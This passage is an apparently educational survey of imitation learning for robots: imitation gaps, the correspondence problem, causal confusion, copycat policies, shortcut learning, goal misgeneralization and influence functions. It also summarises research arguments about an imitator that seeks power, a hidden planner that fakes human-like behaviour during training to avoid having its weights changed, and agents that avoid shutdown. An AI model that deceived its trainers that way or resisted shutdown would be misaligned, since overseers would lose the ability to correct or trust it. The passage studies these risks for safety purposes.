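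Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem has no solution without prior information about the cost of exploring. In their experiments, they also assumed that engineers know in advance where exploring is safe, and they used an exact formula to update the learner's beliefs about the hidden facts. An overseer therefore needs to know the value of $k$ and the list of permitted situations, because two learners with identical demonstrations could behave very differently in front of the tiger's door if their values of $k$ differ.

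### Training a demonstrator the learner can copy

When the demonstrator is itself a trained policy, engineers can prevent the gap by restricting the information that policy uses. RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, trains two encoders, networks that turn observations into vectors, one for the demonstrator's observations and one for the learner's. Training makes the two encoders' vectors similar when they come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments, which favours information that both sets of observations contain. The demonstrator then learns the task by reinforcement learning with only these vectors as input. To deploy the learner, engineers replace the demonstrator's encoder with the learner's and keep the rest of the policy.

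Mammadov and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. In Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and must reach one of the four corners, but only the demonstrator is told which one. In TunnelVision, the demonstrator sees obstacles on every side, while the learner sees only those in front of it. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. In QuarterCheetah, the agent is a running robot, and the learner receives partly masked images. The first three columns show the learner's success rate, and the last shows its total reward. SITT is an earlier method that penalises the demonstrator for actions that are hard for the learner to copy.

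| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning from the learner's observations | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The unrestricted demonstrator succeeded every time in the first three tasks and earned 2,187 in the fourth. Cloning's 24% in Corners is about what an agent would get by heading for one corner at random and never trying another. The task is easy even without the hidden information, because visiting the corners in turn takes at most 28 moves and the limit is 60. DAgger's large improvement in CollectHealth suggests that most of cloning's failures there came from drifting into unfamiliar situations. In the other three tasks, DAgger helped little or hurt performance.

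A control experiment suggests that missing information caused the gap. When the learners had the same information as the demonstrator, all the earlier imitation methods matched or nearly matched its performance.

Mammadov and colleagues also tested what information the demonstrator's vectors contained. In Corners, a probe for the target corner was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, while a probe for the agent's position was right every time. An overseer could run the same test before deployment to look for reliance on private information. The test matters because the restriction is easy to break. When the encoders were also trained on the reward, the demonstrator still solved Corners every time, but the learner's success rate fell to 28%.

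RAIL has no formal guarantee, and it needs pairs of observations from the same moment. Human demonstrators cannot be retrained this way, but engineers can restrict what they see, for example by letting the operator see only the arm's camera images. If the operator then has to move the arm to look behind a box, the demonstration will include that search. Restricting the view doesn't remove what the operator already knows, such as which cupboard the cups are in.

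### A demonstrator with another body

Even a demonstrator who sees exactly what the learner sees may move in ways the learner cannot. Copying then requires a rule for matching the demonstrator's actions to the learner's. Finding this rule is called the correspondence problem. It arises with videos of people and with recordings from robots of a different shape. Remote control largely avoids it because the recordings contain the robot's own commands.

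One possible rule is to copy the joint angles. Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane, with segments of length $l_1$ and $l_2$, a shoulder angle $\theta_1$ measured from the horizontal, and an elbow angle $\theta_2$ measured from the line of the upper arm. Its hand is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

When a person's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long, setting the shoulder at 30 degrees and the elbow at 60 puts the hand 26 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 45 above it. The same angles put the gripper of a robot with segments of 40 and 35 centimetres 35 centimetres in front and 55 above. The two positions are 13 centimetres apart, which is more than enough to make the robot miss a cup.

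Copying the hand's position fixes this but leaves the elbow's position undetermined. The two-segment arm can usually reach a point with its elbow bent either way, and an arm with more joints can often do so in infinitely many ways. Some of those could sweep the neighbouring glass off the counter, and the demonstration doesn't determine which one the robot will use. A third rule is to copy the effect, so that all actions that put the cup on the shelf count as the same. This leaves the learner to choose the grip, the force and the path.

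Each rule therefore determines which predictions the demonstrations can support. An overseer may learn where cups should go from a video of a person moving them, but the video provides much less evidence about whether the robot's elbow will clear the glass, or whether a gripper will hold a cup that the person supported from below with two fingers.

Video also lacks commands and direct measurements of force. To use it for behaviour cloning, engineers have to estimate the hand's path from the images and convert it into robot commands. The validation loss then measures agreement with the converted commands. If the conversion places every grasp 2 centimetres too high, the training and held-out labels both contain the error. A policy that learned these labels perfectly would have a very low loss but miss the handle. Replaying some converted commands on the robot, without the policy, would expose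 this kind of error.

When the demonstrator and learner have different bodies, there is often an imitation gap as well, because they can see different things. A person can lean to one side to see past their own hand, but an arm with a fixed camera cannot. In the real-robot experiments of Boyalakuntla and colleagues, the demonstrator needed a full view of the scene and withdrew the arm 16.8 times per trial to get one. The learner kept working with partial views and finished in 67 seconds, compared with 193 for the demonstrator. It succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with the demonstrator's 95%.

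Engineers can also pool recordings from several bodies to train one policy. The images usually reveal which body is acting, because they show either a human hand or a robot gripper. A network could therefore learn largely separate rules for each, and the human recordings would then have little effect on how the policy controls the gripper. The loss could still be low on both parts of the data, so a more informative test is to include a task, such as putting cups in a dishwasher, only in the human recordings and compare policies trained with and without those recordings. RAIL's method of forcing two kinds of observation to share a representation can't be applied directly here, because separate recordings of people and robots contain no matching moments.

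### Copying someone who plans

People often choose an action by considering its consequences. A learner that copies their actions well might learn to do this too, but it could get the details wrong in ways the demonstrations don't show. Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that this could make imitation dangerous.

Krueger's argument starts from a flexible network whose training favours simple explanations. If it is trained on human decisions, it should learn a good but inexact approximation of the process behind them, including planning. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the network might learn a version of the planning without those limits. It would then probably pursue instrumental goals, meaning things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as resources or control. Krueger is particularly concerned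 that planning without human limits may be simpler to describe than planning with them.

Krueger was unsure how much this matters, for three reasons. The person may have information the learner lacks, in which case the learned solution may look very different from the person's planning. Small mistakes in copying may be harmless. And engineers could restrict the network so that it cannot represent planning.

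Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An imitator that gained control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. The historical record is weak evidence about motives, because people may have wanted control but been unable to take it. It does suggest that an imitator with roughly human abilities would face the same obstacles, in which case some of its safety comes from its limited power.

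Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that a planner without human limits would first try to secure control over its surroundings, to make sure it succeeded. No person has ever behaved like that, so the recordings are strong evidence against their having come from such a planner. Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that acts like a person in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few, but they reject it as needlessly complicated because a single description of human behaviour covers the whole dataset.

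Evidence can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human-like one, and the learner halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit. The odds then start at $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of the unlimited planner. Suppose that at each recorded decision the human-like planner gives the person's choice a probability of 0.9, and the unlimited planner gives it 0.5. Each decision multiplies those odds by 5/9, so after 118 decisions the human-like planner is more probable.

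If the two planners predict the same choices in the recorded situations, no number of recordings will change the odds between them. An arm bolted to a counter can't gain control of anything, so the quickest way to put a cup on the shelf may be the same for a planner that looks one minute ahead and one that looks ahead without limit. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strongest for a learner trained on a broad range of human behaviour, including situations in which people could have sought more control and didn't. It is weaker for a learner with narrow data, although such a learner is also less likely to know enough to plan anything dangerous.

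The same reasoning applies to ordinary failures. Suppose the person always puts a cup in the nearest free space on the shelf, even if this leaves no room for a jug that comes later. Recordings with a jug in view would distinguish a learner that plans only for the cup from one that plans for the whole counter. If no recording includes a jug, an overseer cannot tell from the data which way the robot will plan when one appears.

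Krueger had heard the argument from elimination before Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared. He called it very good but was unsure how conclusive it was, because he was thinking of a neural network rather than an ideal Bayesian learner that weighs every hypothesis. He suggested that a network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the human restrictions on planning, so for part of training it would plan without them.

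How much that period matters depends on whether the policy acts during it. In plain behaviour cloning from recordings, the network's outputs are used only to calculate the loss until training ends. Partly trained policies do control the robot in DAgger, and when engineers test versions saved midway through training. Engineers could also stop training too early. Krueger's answer therefore requires that the policy learn in a particular order and also that it act during that period. Cohen and Hutter's reply requires that training continue until the policy has learned the human restrictions, and that the data include cases where those restrictions make a difference.

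Cohen and Hutter also discuss the argument that a network might contain a planner that has its own goal and deliberately imitates people during training, to avoid changes to its weights, but behaves differently once deployed. Such a planner would fit the demonstrations as well as an honest imitator, so no amount of matching behaviour could rule it out.

Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely for two reasons. First, a planner that arises because it helps predict human actions doesn't need to represent a world that continues after the current prediction, so it would have no reason to plan for deployment. Second, the planner would be redundant, because during training it would only approve the output of the part of the network that simulates a person, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. Further training should therefore tend to remove it. They acknowledge that the second argument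 depends on the network's architecture and isn't conclusive. Both arguments are about what training tends to produce, and an overseer couldn't confirm either from the demonstrations.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that can use several models of the demonstrator at once. It weights each model by how well that model predicted the demonstrator's past choices. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number set in advance.

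For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. If $\Pi_t^\alpha$ is the set of kept models at step $t$ and $h$ the history so far, the probability that it takes action $a$ on its own is

$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_t^\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

These minimum values usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability, $\theta$. Suppose one kept model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If the models gave identical probabilities, it would never ask.

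If the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. When the times it asks are included, an action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, so an action the demonstrator would never take has zero probability.

The results cover whole sequences of events as well as single steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero. The results allow for a world that never resets, whereas earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after a failure, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash.

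In one simulated example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent and $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three in eight steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly one recommendation in 25.

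Unlike the argument about elimination, this design answers Krueger's concern without first having to rule out the unlimited planner. If a human-like planner and an unlimited planner are both among the kept models and they disagree, the imitator becomes more likely to ask, and it can take on its own only actions that are possible under both. But the human-like planner has to be among the kept models. With starting odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 against it, this would require $\alpha$ to be below about $10^{-30}$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models, so they disagree more often and the imitator asks more questions.

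The guarantee also requires the list of models to include the demonstrator's true policy. In theory the list could contain every computer program, but nobody could run such a list. Neural network policies don't maintain weights over explicit models of the demonstrator, although Cohen and colleagues mention experiments that used disagreement among several trained imitators to decide when to ask the demonstrator. The demonstrator must also remain available indefinitely and answer in time, which is difficult if the robot asks while a cup is falling.

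The mathematics also assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the history that the imitator sees. This assumption fails in Poisoned Doors, where the demonstrator has information the imitator lacks. A conservative imitator would gradually learn that the demonstrator opens each of the five unlocked doors a fifth of the time. Once its models agreed on this, it would have no uncertainty left about the demonstrator's behaviour, so it would stop asking for help and open doors at random, scoring −1.2 on average. An imitator's requests for help are therefore a useful warning sign only if an overseer has already checked that the demonstrator used no hidden information.

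None of these arguments carries over automatically to a policy that continues with reinforcement learning after copying people. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the copied policy, hoping to keep behaviour close to what a person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't reliably work when the copied policy is a Bayesian imitator. In unfamiliar situations, such an imitator gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, and reinforcement learning can exploit them with only a small penalty. They propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks for help instead, because it gives such actions little or no probability.

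## Why several rules fit the same training data

A learner may learn a different rule from the demonstrator's even if it sees the same things and can move in the same way. If the red cup was always the nearest one in a robot arm's training recordings, the arm might learn to choose cups by colour or by distance. This is underdetermination, in which several rules fit the evidence equally well but give different predictions for situations outside it.

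### Rules that agree on every recording

Many rules can fit the same recordings. If the recordings leave out 20 kinds of situation, and the arm could pick up either of two cups in each, then $2^{20}$ rules, or about a million, agree on all the training data. The data alone therefore cannot determine what the arm will do in those situations. But the rules are not all equally likely, because most of them choose a cup arbitrarily in each situation, and a neural network is unlikely to learn such a rule.

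Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, analyse policies whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. One of their examples is a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Let $c$ be how far along the counter the cup is from its average position in the recordings, and $b$ the same for the bowl. The two objects always move together, so $b = c$. Suppose the policy reaches for the point

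$$w_c\,c + w_b\,b$$

Any weights with $w_c + w_b = 1$ then reproduce every recorded action exactly. The arm follows the cup if $w_c = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, and the bowl if $w_c = 0$ and $w_b = 1$. If someone moves only the bowl by 30 centimetres, the gripper misses the cup by $30\,w_b$ centimetres.

In the general case, Dai and colleagues write the learned weights as $\hat W = W^* + V$, where $W^*$ are the demonstrator's weights and $V$ is any matrix that gives zero when multiplied by the training inputs. More demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup don't rule out any $V$, because each $V$ also gives zero on those inputs. A single demonstration with the bowl somewhere else can rule some out.

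### Inputs that make a copied policy worse

Causal confusion occurs when a policy learns to act on a cue that was correlated with the demonstrator's reasons for acting but was not one of them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. When that policy drives, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until it brakes. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in the road instead.

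De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, and gave one policy in each pair the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation loss and the reward.

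The extra input can also be a natural one, such as a car's recent path. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game, which compared two policies that were identical except that only one received this input. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989, so choosing by validation loss would have favoured it. But it drove only a little over half as far, needed 2.94 interventions on average compared with 1.30, and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

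The brake light is a particularly bad cue because the policy's own actions control it. Colour and distance are correlated in the cup recordings only because of how someone arranged the counter, so the arm may work well until the arrangement changes. But the brake light stops being a sign of the need to brake as soon as the policy takes over from the driver, even on the same road.

### Repeating the previous action

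In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study the most common form of this confusion, which they call the copycat problem. For example, if a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 100 frames and then driving for 100, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at the frame where the light turns green. When the policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action and never leaves the light. Its error rate $\epsilon$ on the recording is 0.5%, but over $T = 200$ frames the bound $T\epsilon$ on the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is 1, which gives no assurance.

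According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its observations. For example, two consecutive images show whether a car is moving, which gives information about the driver's last action that a single image doesn't.

The experiments used six simulated bodies and hid all velocities, so that a policy would have a legitimate use for earlier observations. The table gives the total reward averaged over five training runs with different random starting weights.

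| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two observations, with remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

A second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, so more input didn't make these policies worse overall. But they still fell well short of the demonstrator, and Wen and colleagues tested whether copying was the reason. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and in Hopper the squared error was about eight times smaller. The policy tended to earn less in tasks where this difference was larger.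 This correlation doesn't prove that copying caused the low rewards, because it covers only six tasks and an agent that has fallen over might also move more predictably. The way some agents moved also supports the explanation. One Walker2d agent kept its right knee straight until it fell, and some HalfCheetah agents never moved from rest, much like the frozen arms in Cowling's trials.

The remedy adds a second network that is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Training also changes those features until the second network fails. The second network receives the correct next action as well, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. The version in the table also limits how much information the features can carry. Without that limit, the second network raised the reward in Hopper from 293 to 683, but it made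 the error on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement with images as input, which limits the method's usefulness for robots with cameras.

Keeping the history fixed while changing what the policy should do next can expose a copycat. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) applies this test to recorded traffic. From 3,888 scenes, it creates about 9,100 by keeping the first second of each recording and adding new destinations, such as one that requires a turn. A planner trained by imitation reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the expanded set.

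That drop is partly unavoidable, because the imitation planner isn't given the destination. Zhou and colleagues also had it follow whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the destination, which raised the figure to 31%. A planner that was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, and was given the destination, reached it in 50% of the expanded set. But it collided or left the road in 49% of scenes, compared with about 25% for the imitation planner, which got stuck more often.

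### Shortcuts between separately collected datasets

The way people assemble large robot datasets can create misleading cues. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings, combines sub-datasets that different teams made with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that each sub-dataset has far less visual variety than common image datasets, and that the sub-datasets hardly overlap. A policy can therefore recognise a sub-dataset from the background and guess the task from that. This is shortcut learning, or reliance on features irrelevant to the task. In a simulated test, the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different sub-dataset.

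Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the camera position, is tied to a relevant factor $u$, such as the task. The measure compares the information they share, $I(u,v)$, with the variety in each, which is its entropy $H$:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Suppose there are two equally large sub-datasets that share no camera positions or tasks, and that within each one every camera position is equally likely for every task. The camera position then reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to, and nothing else about the task. That is one bit of information, so $I(u,v) = 1$. The total variety in $u$ is one bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average variety within them, and the same is true of $v$. If $C$ is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, then

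$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

If each sub-dataset has one camera position and one task, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1, so the camera position fully determines the task. If each has four equally likely camera positions and four equally likely tasks, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

More variety of this kind makes the shortcut less useful but does not remove it, because the camera position still reveals the sub-dataset. Removing it requires sub-datasets that share tasks and camera positions fairly evenly. If two cameras film the same two tasks, but each films a different one 90% of the time, then guessing the task from the camera is still right 90% of the time.

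A real-robot experiment shows that very little shared data may be enough. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on recordings of one object from camera A and another object from camera B. They then swapped the cameras and gave the original instructions. People scored how strongly the robot tended to do the task paired with that camera in training, with 0 meaning no shortcut.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
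|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object helped, even though the new recordings never showed the first two objects from the other camera. The generated images did show those missing combinations but helped less, perhaps because the image generator introduced flaws. $\pi_0$ learned the shortcut during fine-tuning despite its extensive pretraining.

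More variety can even hurt performance. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. MiniVLA, a small VLA, saw its success rate on new combinations fall to zero. An overseer who only counted camera positions would have expected an improvement, but a table with tasks as rows and camera positions as columns would have shown the problem, because most of its cells would be empty. Such a table can only include cues that someone thought to list, and Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues the policies trained on the full collection rely on.

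### Goals that fit the same rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy that never braked would soon receive a low reward. But rewards are also limited to the situations that training includes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of goals that remain possible. A goal here is a list $\theta$ that assigns a reward to every state of the environment. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the states the agent visits in training and $f(s)$ the action the trained agent takes in state $s$. The training-compatible goal set is

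$$G_T = \{\theta : f(s) \text{ has the highest expected reward under } \theta \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\}$$

The definition does not directly constrain rewards in states outside $S_{\text{train}}$, so these rewards can differ greatly between goals in the set. If ties are allowed, the set also includes a goal that gives zero reward everywhere, because every action is equally good under that goal. Being in the set is therefore weak evidence that a goal describes the agent.

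Krakovna and Kramar apply the definition to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right of the level during training, the set includes both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

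This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with plain failure in a game where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. An overseer may notice a stuck robot more easily than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

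Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned colour and not shape. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When they reversed the ratio for the test, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although extra keys earned nothing.

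A policy's own success can also create the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world to collect apples, which earned 1 point each, and avoid monsters, which took away 1 point per collision. Agents could also pick up shields, and a monster's collision with a shielded agent destroyed both the monster and the shield. Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

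The reward was correct throughout. The agents received points for eating apples and never for shields. But within the first 25 steps, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" produced nearly the same score. The short-episode agents' learned behaviour fell between the two rules, so a learned rule need not match any of the simple alternatives an overseer writes down.

Krakovna and Kramar use the goal set to predict whether an agent will choose to shut down in a new situation. An agent can visit the shutdown state only once but can return to certain other states repeatedly. If it gives enough weight to future rewards, shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of those other states. For any goal in the set under which shutdown is best, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these states gives a new goal under which it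 is not. The new goal is also in the set, because neither state occurred in training. With $n$ such states, there are therefore at least $n$ goals under which shutdown is not best for every goal under which it is. With nine states, shutdown is not best under at least nine goals in ten.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They present all three assumptions as simplifications. The assumption of equal chances looks doubtful because, in the CoinRun experiments, agents with different random seeds consistently behaved as if they had learned the same goal.

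### How varied data narrows the set

When the coin was in a random place in 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents ignored it far less often in the test, and more randomness helped further. But an agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept using the cheese's usual location as a cue until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. An overseer therefore can't assume that randomising 2% of training levels is enough in general.

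When a policy learns by copying demonstrations, we can calculate how much exceptions affect the loss. Suppose the demonstrator always picks the red cup, which is the nearest in 98% of recordings, while a blue cup is nearer in the other 2%. A policy that ignores colour and always gives the nearest cup a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of about 0.1 per choice, while one that reliably follows colour has a loss near 0. Training therefore favours the right rule, but the colour-blind policy still picks the demonstrator's cup in 98% of recordings. An overseer should look at the loss on the exceptions separately, since the average loss could be low even if the policy fails on all of them.

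Extra demonstrations also remove correlations that arise by chance. Suppose the correct action depends on one yes-or-no fact, and an image contains $K$ irrelevant yes-or-no features that vary independently. The expected number that match the fact in all of $n$ demonstrations is $K/2^n$. With 100,000 features, that is about three for 15 demonstrations and about 0.003 for 25. Extra demonstrations don't remove a correlation that comes from how people collect the data, such as a bowl that always stands beside the cup.

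### Interventions and explanations

If engineers can't collect more varied demonstrations, they can change which inputs the policy uses and observe the result. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection of them during training. With $n$ inputs, the network contains $2^n$ policies, one for each subset. They run some of these policies, record the total reward for each run, and fit a simple model of how much each input raises or lowers the reward. They then use the model to choose better subsets for later runs.

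In the two control tasks, this method identified the correct inputs after a few tens of runs. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of demonstrator labels in one task and tens of thousands in the other. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 numbers, which have about a billion possible subsets. The method still matched a policy trained on images without the misleading number. It works best when each input represents one thing, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the inputs of a control task together.

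These interventions require running policies that may rely on the wrong cue, which could be dangerous on a road. Asking the demonstrator to label selected situations avoids some of that risk, but it did not work in the Atari games. An overseer can at least test a suspected cue on recorded images, for example by editing out the brake light and checking whether the policy's commands change.

Demonstrators can also indicate what they are paying attention to. In Dai and colleagues' method, people attach small markers to relevant objects and describe what they are doing as they demonstrate. Software then blacks out the parts of the image that contain no marked or mentioned object, and the policy learns from what remains. Afterwards, a second network learns to produce the same features from the full image, so the robot does not need markers or speech when it runs.

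Ten people tried the method by teaching a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They had five minutes to give demonstrations explained with markers and speech, and five minutes to give ordinary ones. Dai and colleagues then pooled about seven minutes of each kind, 13 demonstrations with explanations and 15 without, and trained policies on each set. The policies trained with explanations succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for behaviour cloning. The other objects on the table were in random positions, and the machine was in one of only two places during training, so coincidences of the kind calculated above may explain some of the cloned policies' failures.

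In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, a robot trained with the method almost always picked it up from the centre too, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, the method also used extra training images labelled with the block's position in other random arrangements, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. The method also depends on people knowing their own reasons. A demonstrator who unconsciously watches a shadow to judge height won't mark the shadow, so the software will hide it.

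### The learner's own biases and random seeds

When several rules fit the data, training still produces one of them. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour cues that are simpler to learn or more often available than the intended goal. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks trained on separate datasets rely more on the cues that differ most between the datasets. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more than the instructions do, which would explain why policies follow the scene and ignore the instructions. These tendencies can help an overseer decide which rules to test first, but they are too vague for reliable predictions.

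Shah and colleagues note that the outcome also depends on chance, including the random weights a network starts with. The cup and bowl show how. Recall that any weights with $w_c + w_b = 1$ fit the data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The two inputs are always equal in the recordings, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Suppose someone later moves only the bowl by 30 centimetres:

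| Starting weights (cup, bowl) | Final weights (cup, bowl) | Distance by which the gripper misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 9 cm |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 15 cm |
| −0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 21 cm |

All three policies have the same training data and final loss, and they behave the same way as long as the bowl stays beside the cup.

In real networks, the effect of the seed varies widely. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds in each experiment. When Wen and colleagues used the same demonstrations to train five HalfCheetah policies with a form of memory, the average reward was 830 with a standard deviation of 398. Cowling's four SmolVLA policies, which also differed only in their seeds, ranged from one that usually stayed frozen to one that always started moving. This may be because seeds matter little when one rule is much easier to learn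 than the others, and a lot when several are about equally easy.

An overseer can train several copies of a policy with different seeds and compare their outputs on images of situations missing from the training data. If the copies disagree, the data don't determine what the policy will do in those situations, and results from one copy may not apply to another. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the CoinRun agents agreed with one another and still ran past the coin.

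## Tracing behaviour to individual demonstrations

When the training data are consistent with several rules, an overseer may want to know which demonstrations led the policy to the one it learned. Suppose an arm trained on 200 demonstrations sometimes sweeps a glass off the counter. To see how each demonstration affected this behaviour, engineers could retrain the policy 200 times, leaving out a different demonstration each time, and test every result. An influence function instead estimates, without retraining, how the existing policy's behaviour would change if a given demonstration were left out.

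### The influence of one training example

Let $f$ be any number we want to predict about the trained policy, such as the probability of a particular action. Training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples. If we give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average, the influence function is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ increases from zero:

$$\Psi(z) = \left.\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

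The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ is the direction in which changing the network's weights $\theta$ would increase the loss on $z$ fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement large in directions that barely affect the loss on the rest of the data and small in directions where that loss would rise steeply. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in $f$.

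Each example normally has weight $1/n$, so leaving one out means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The predicted change in $f$ is then $-\Psi(z)/n$.

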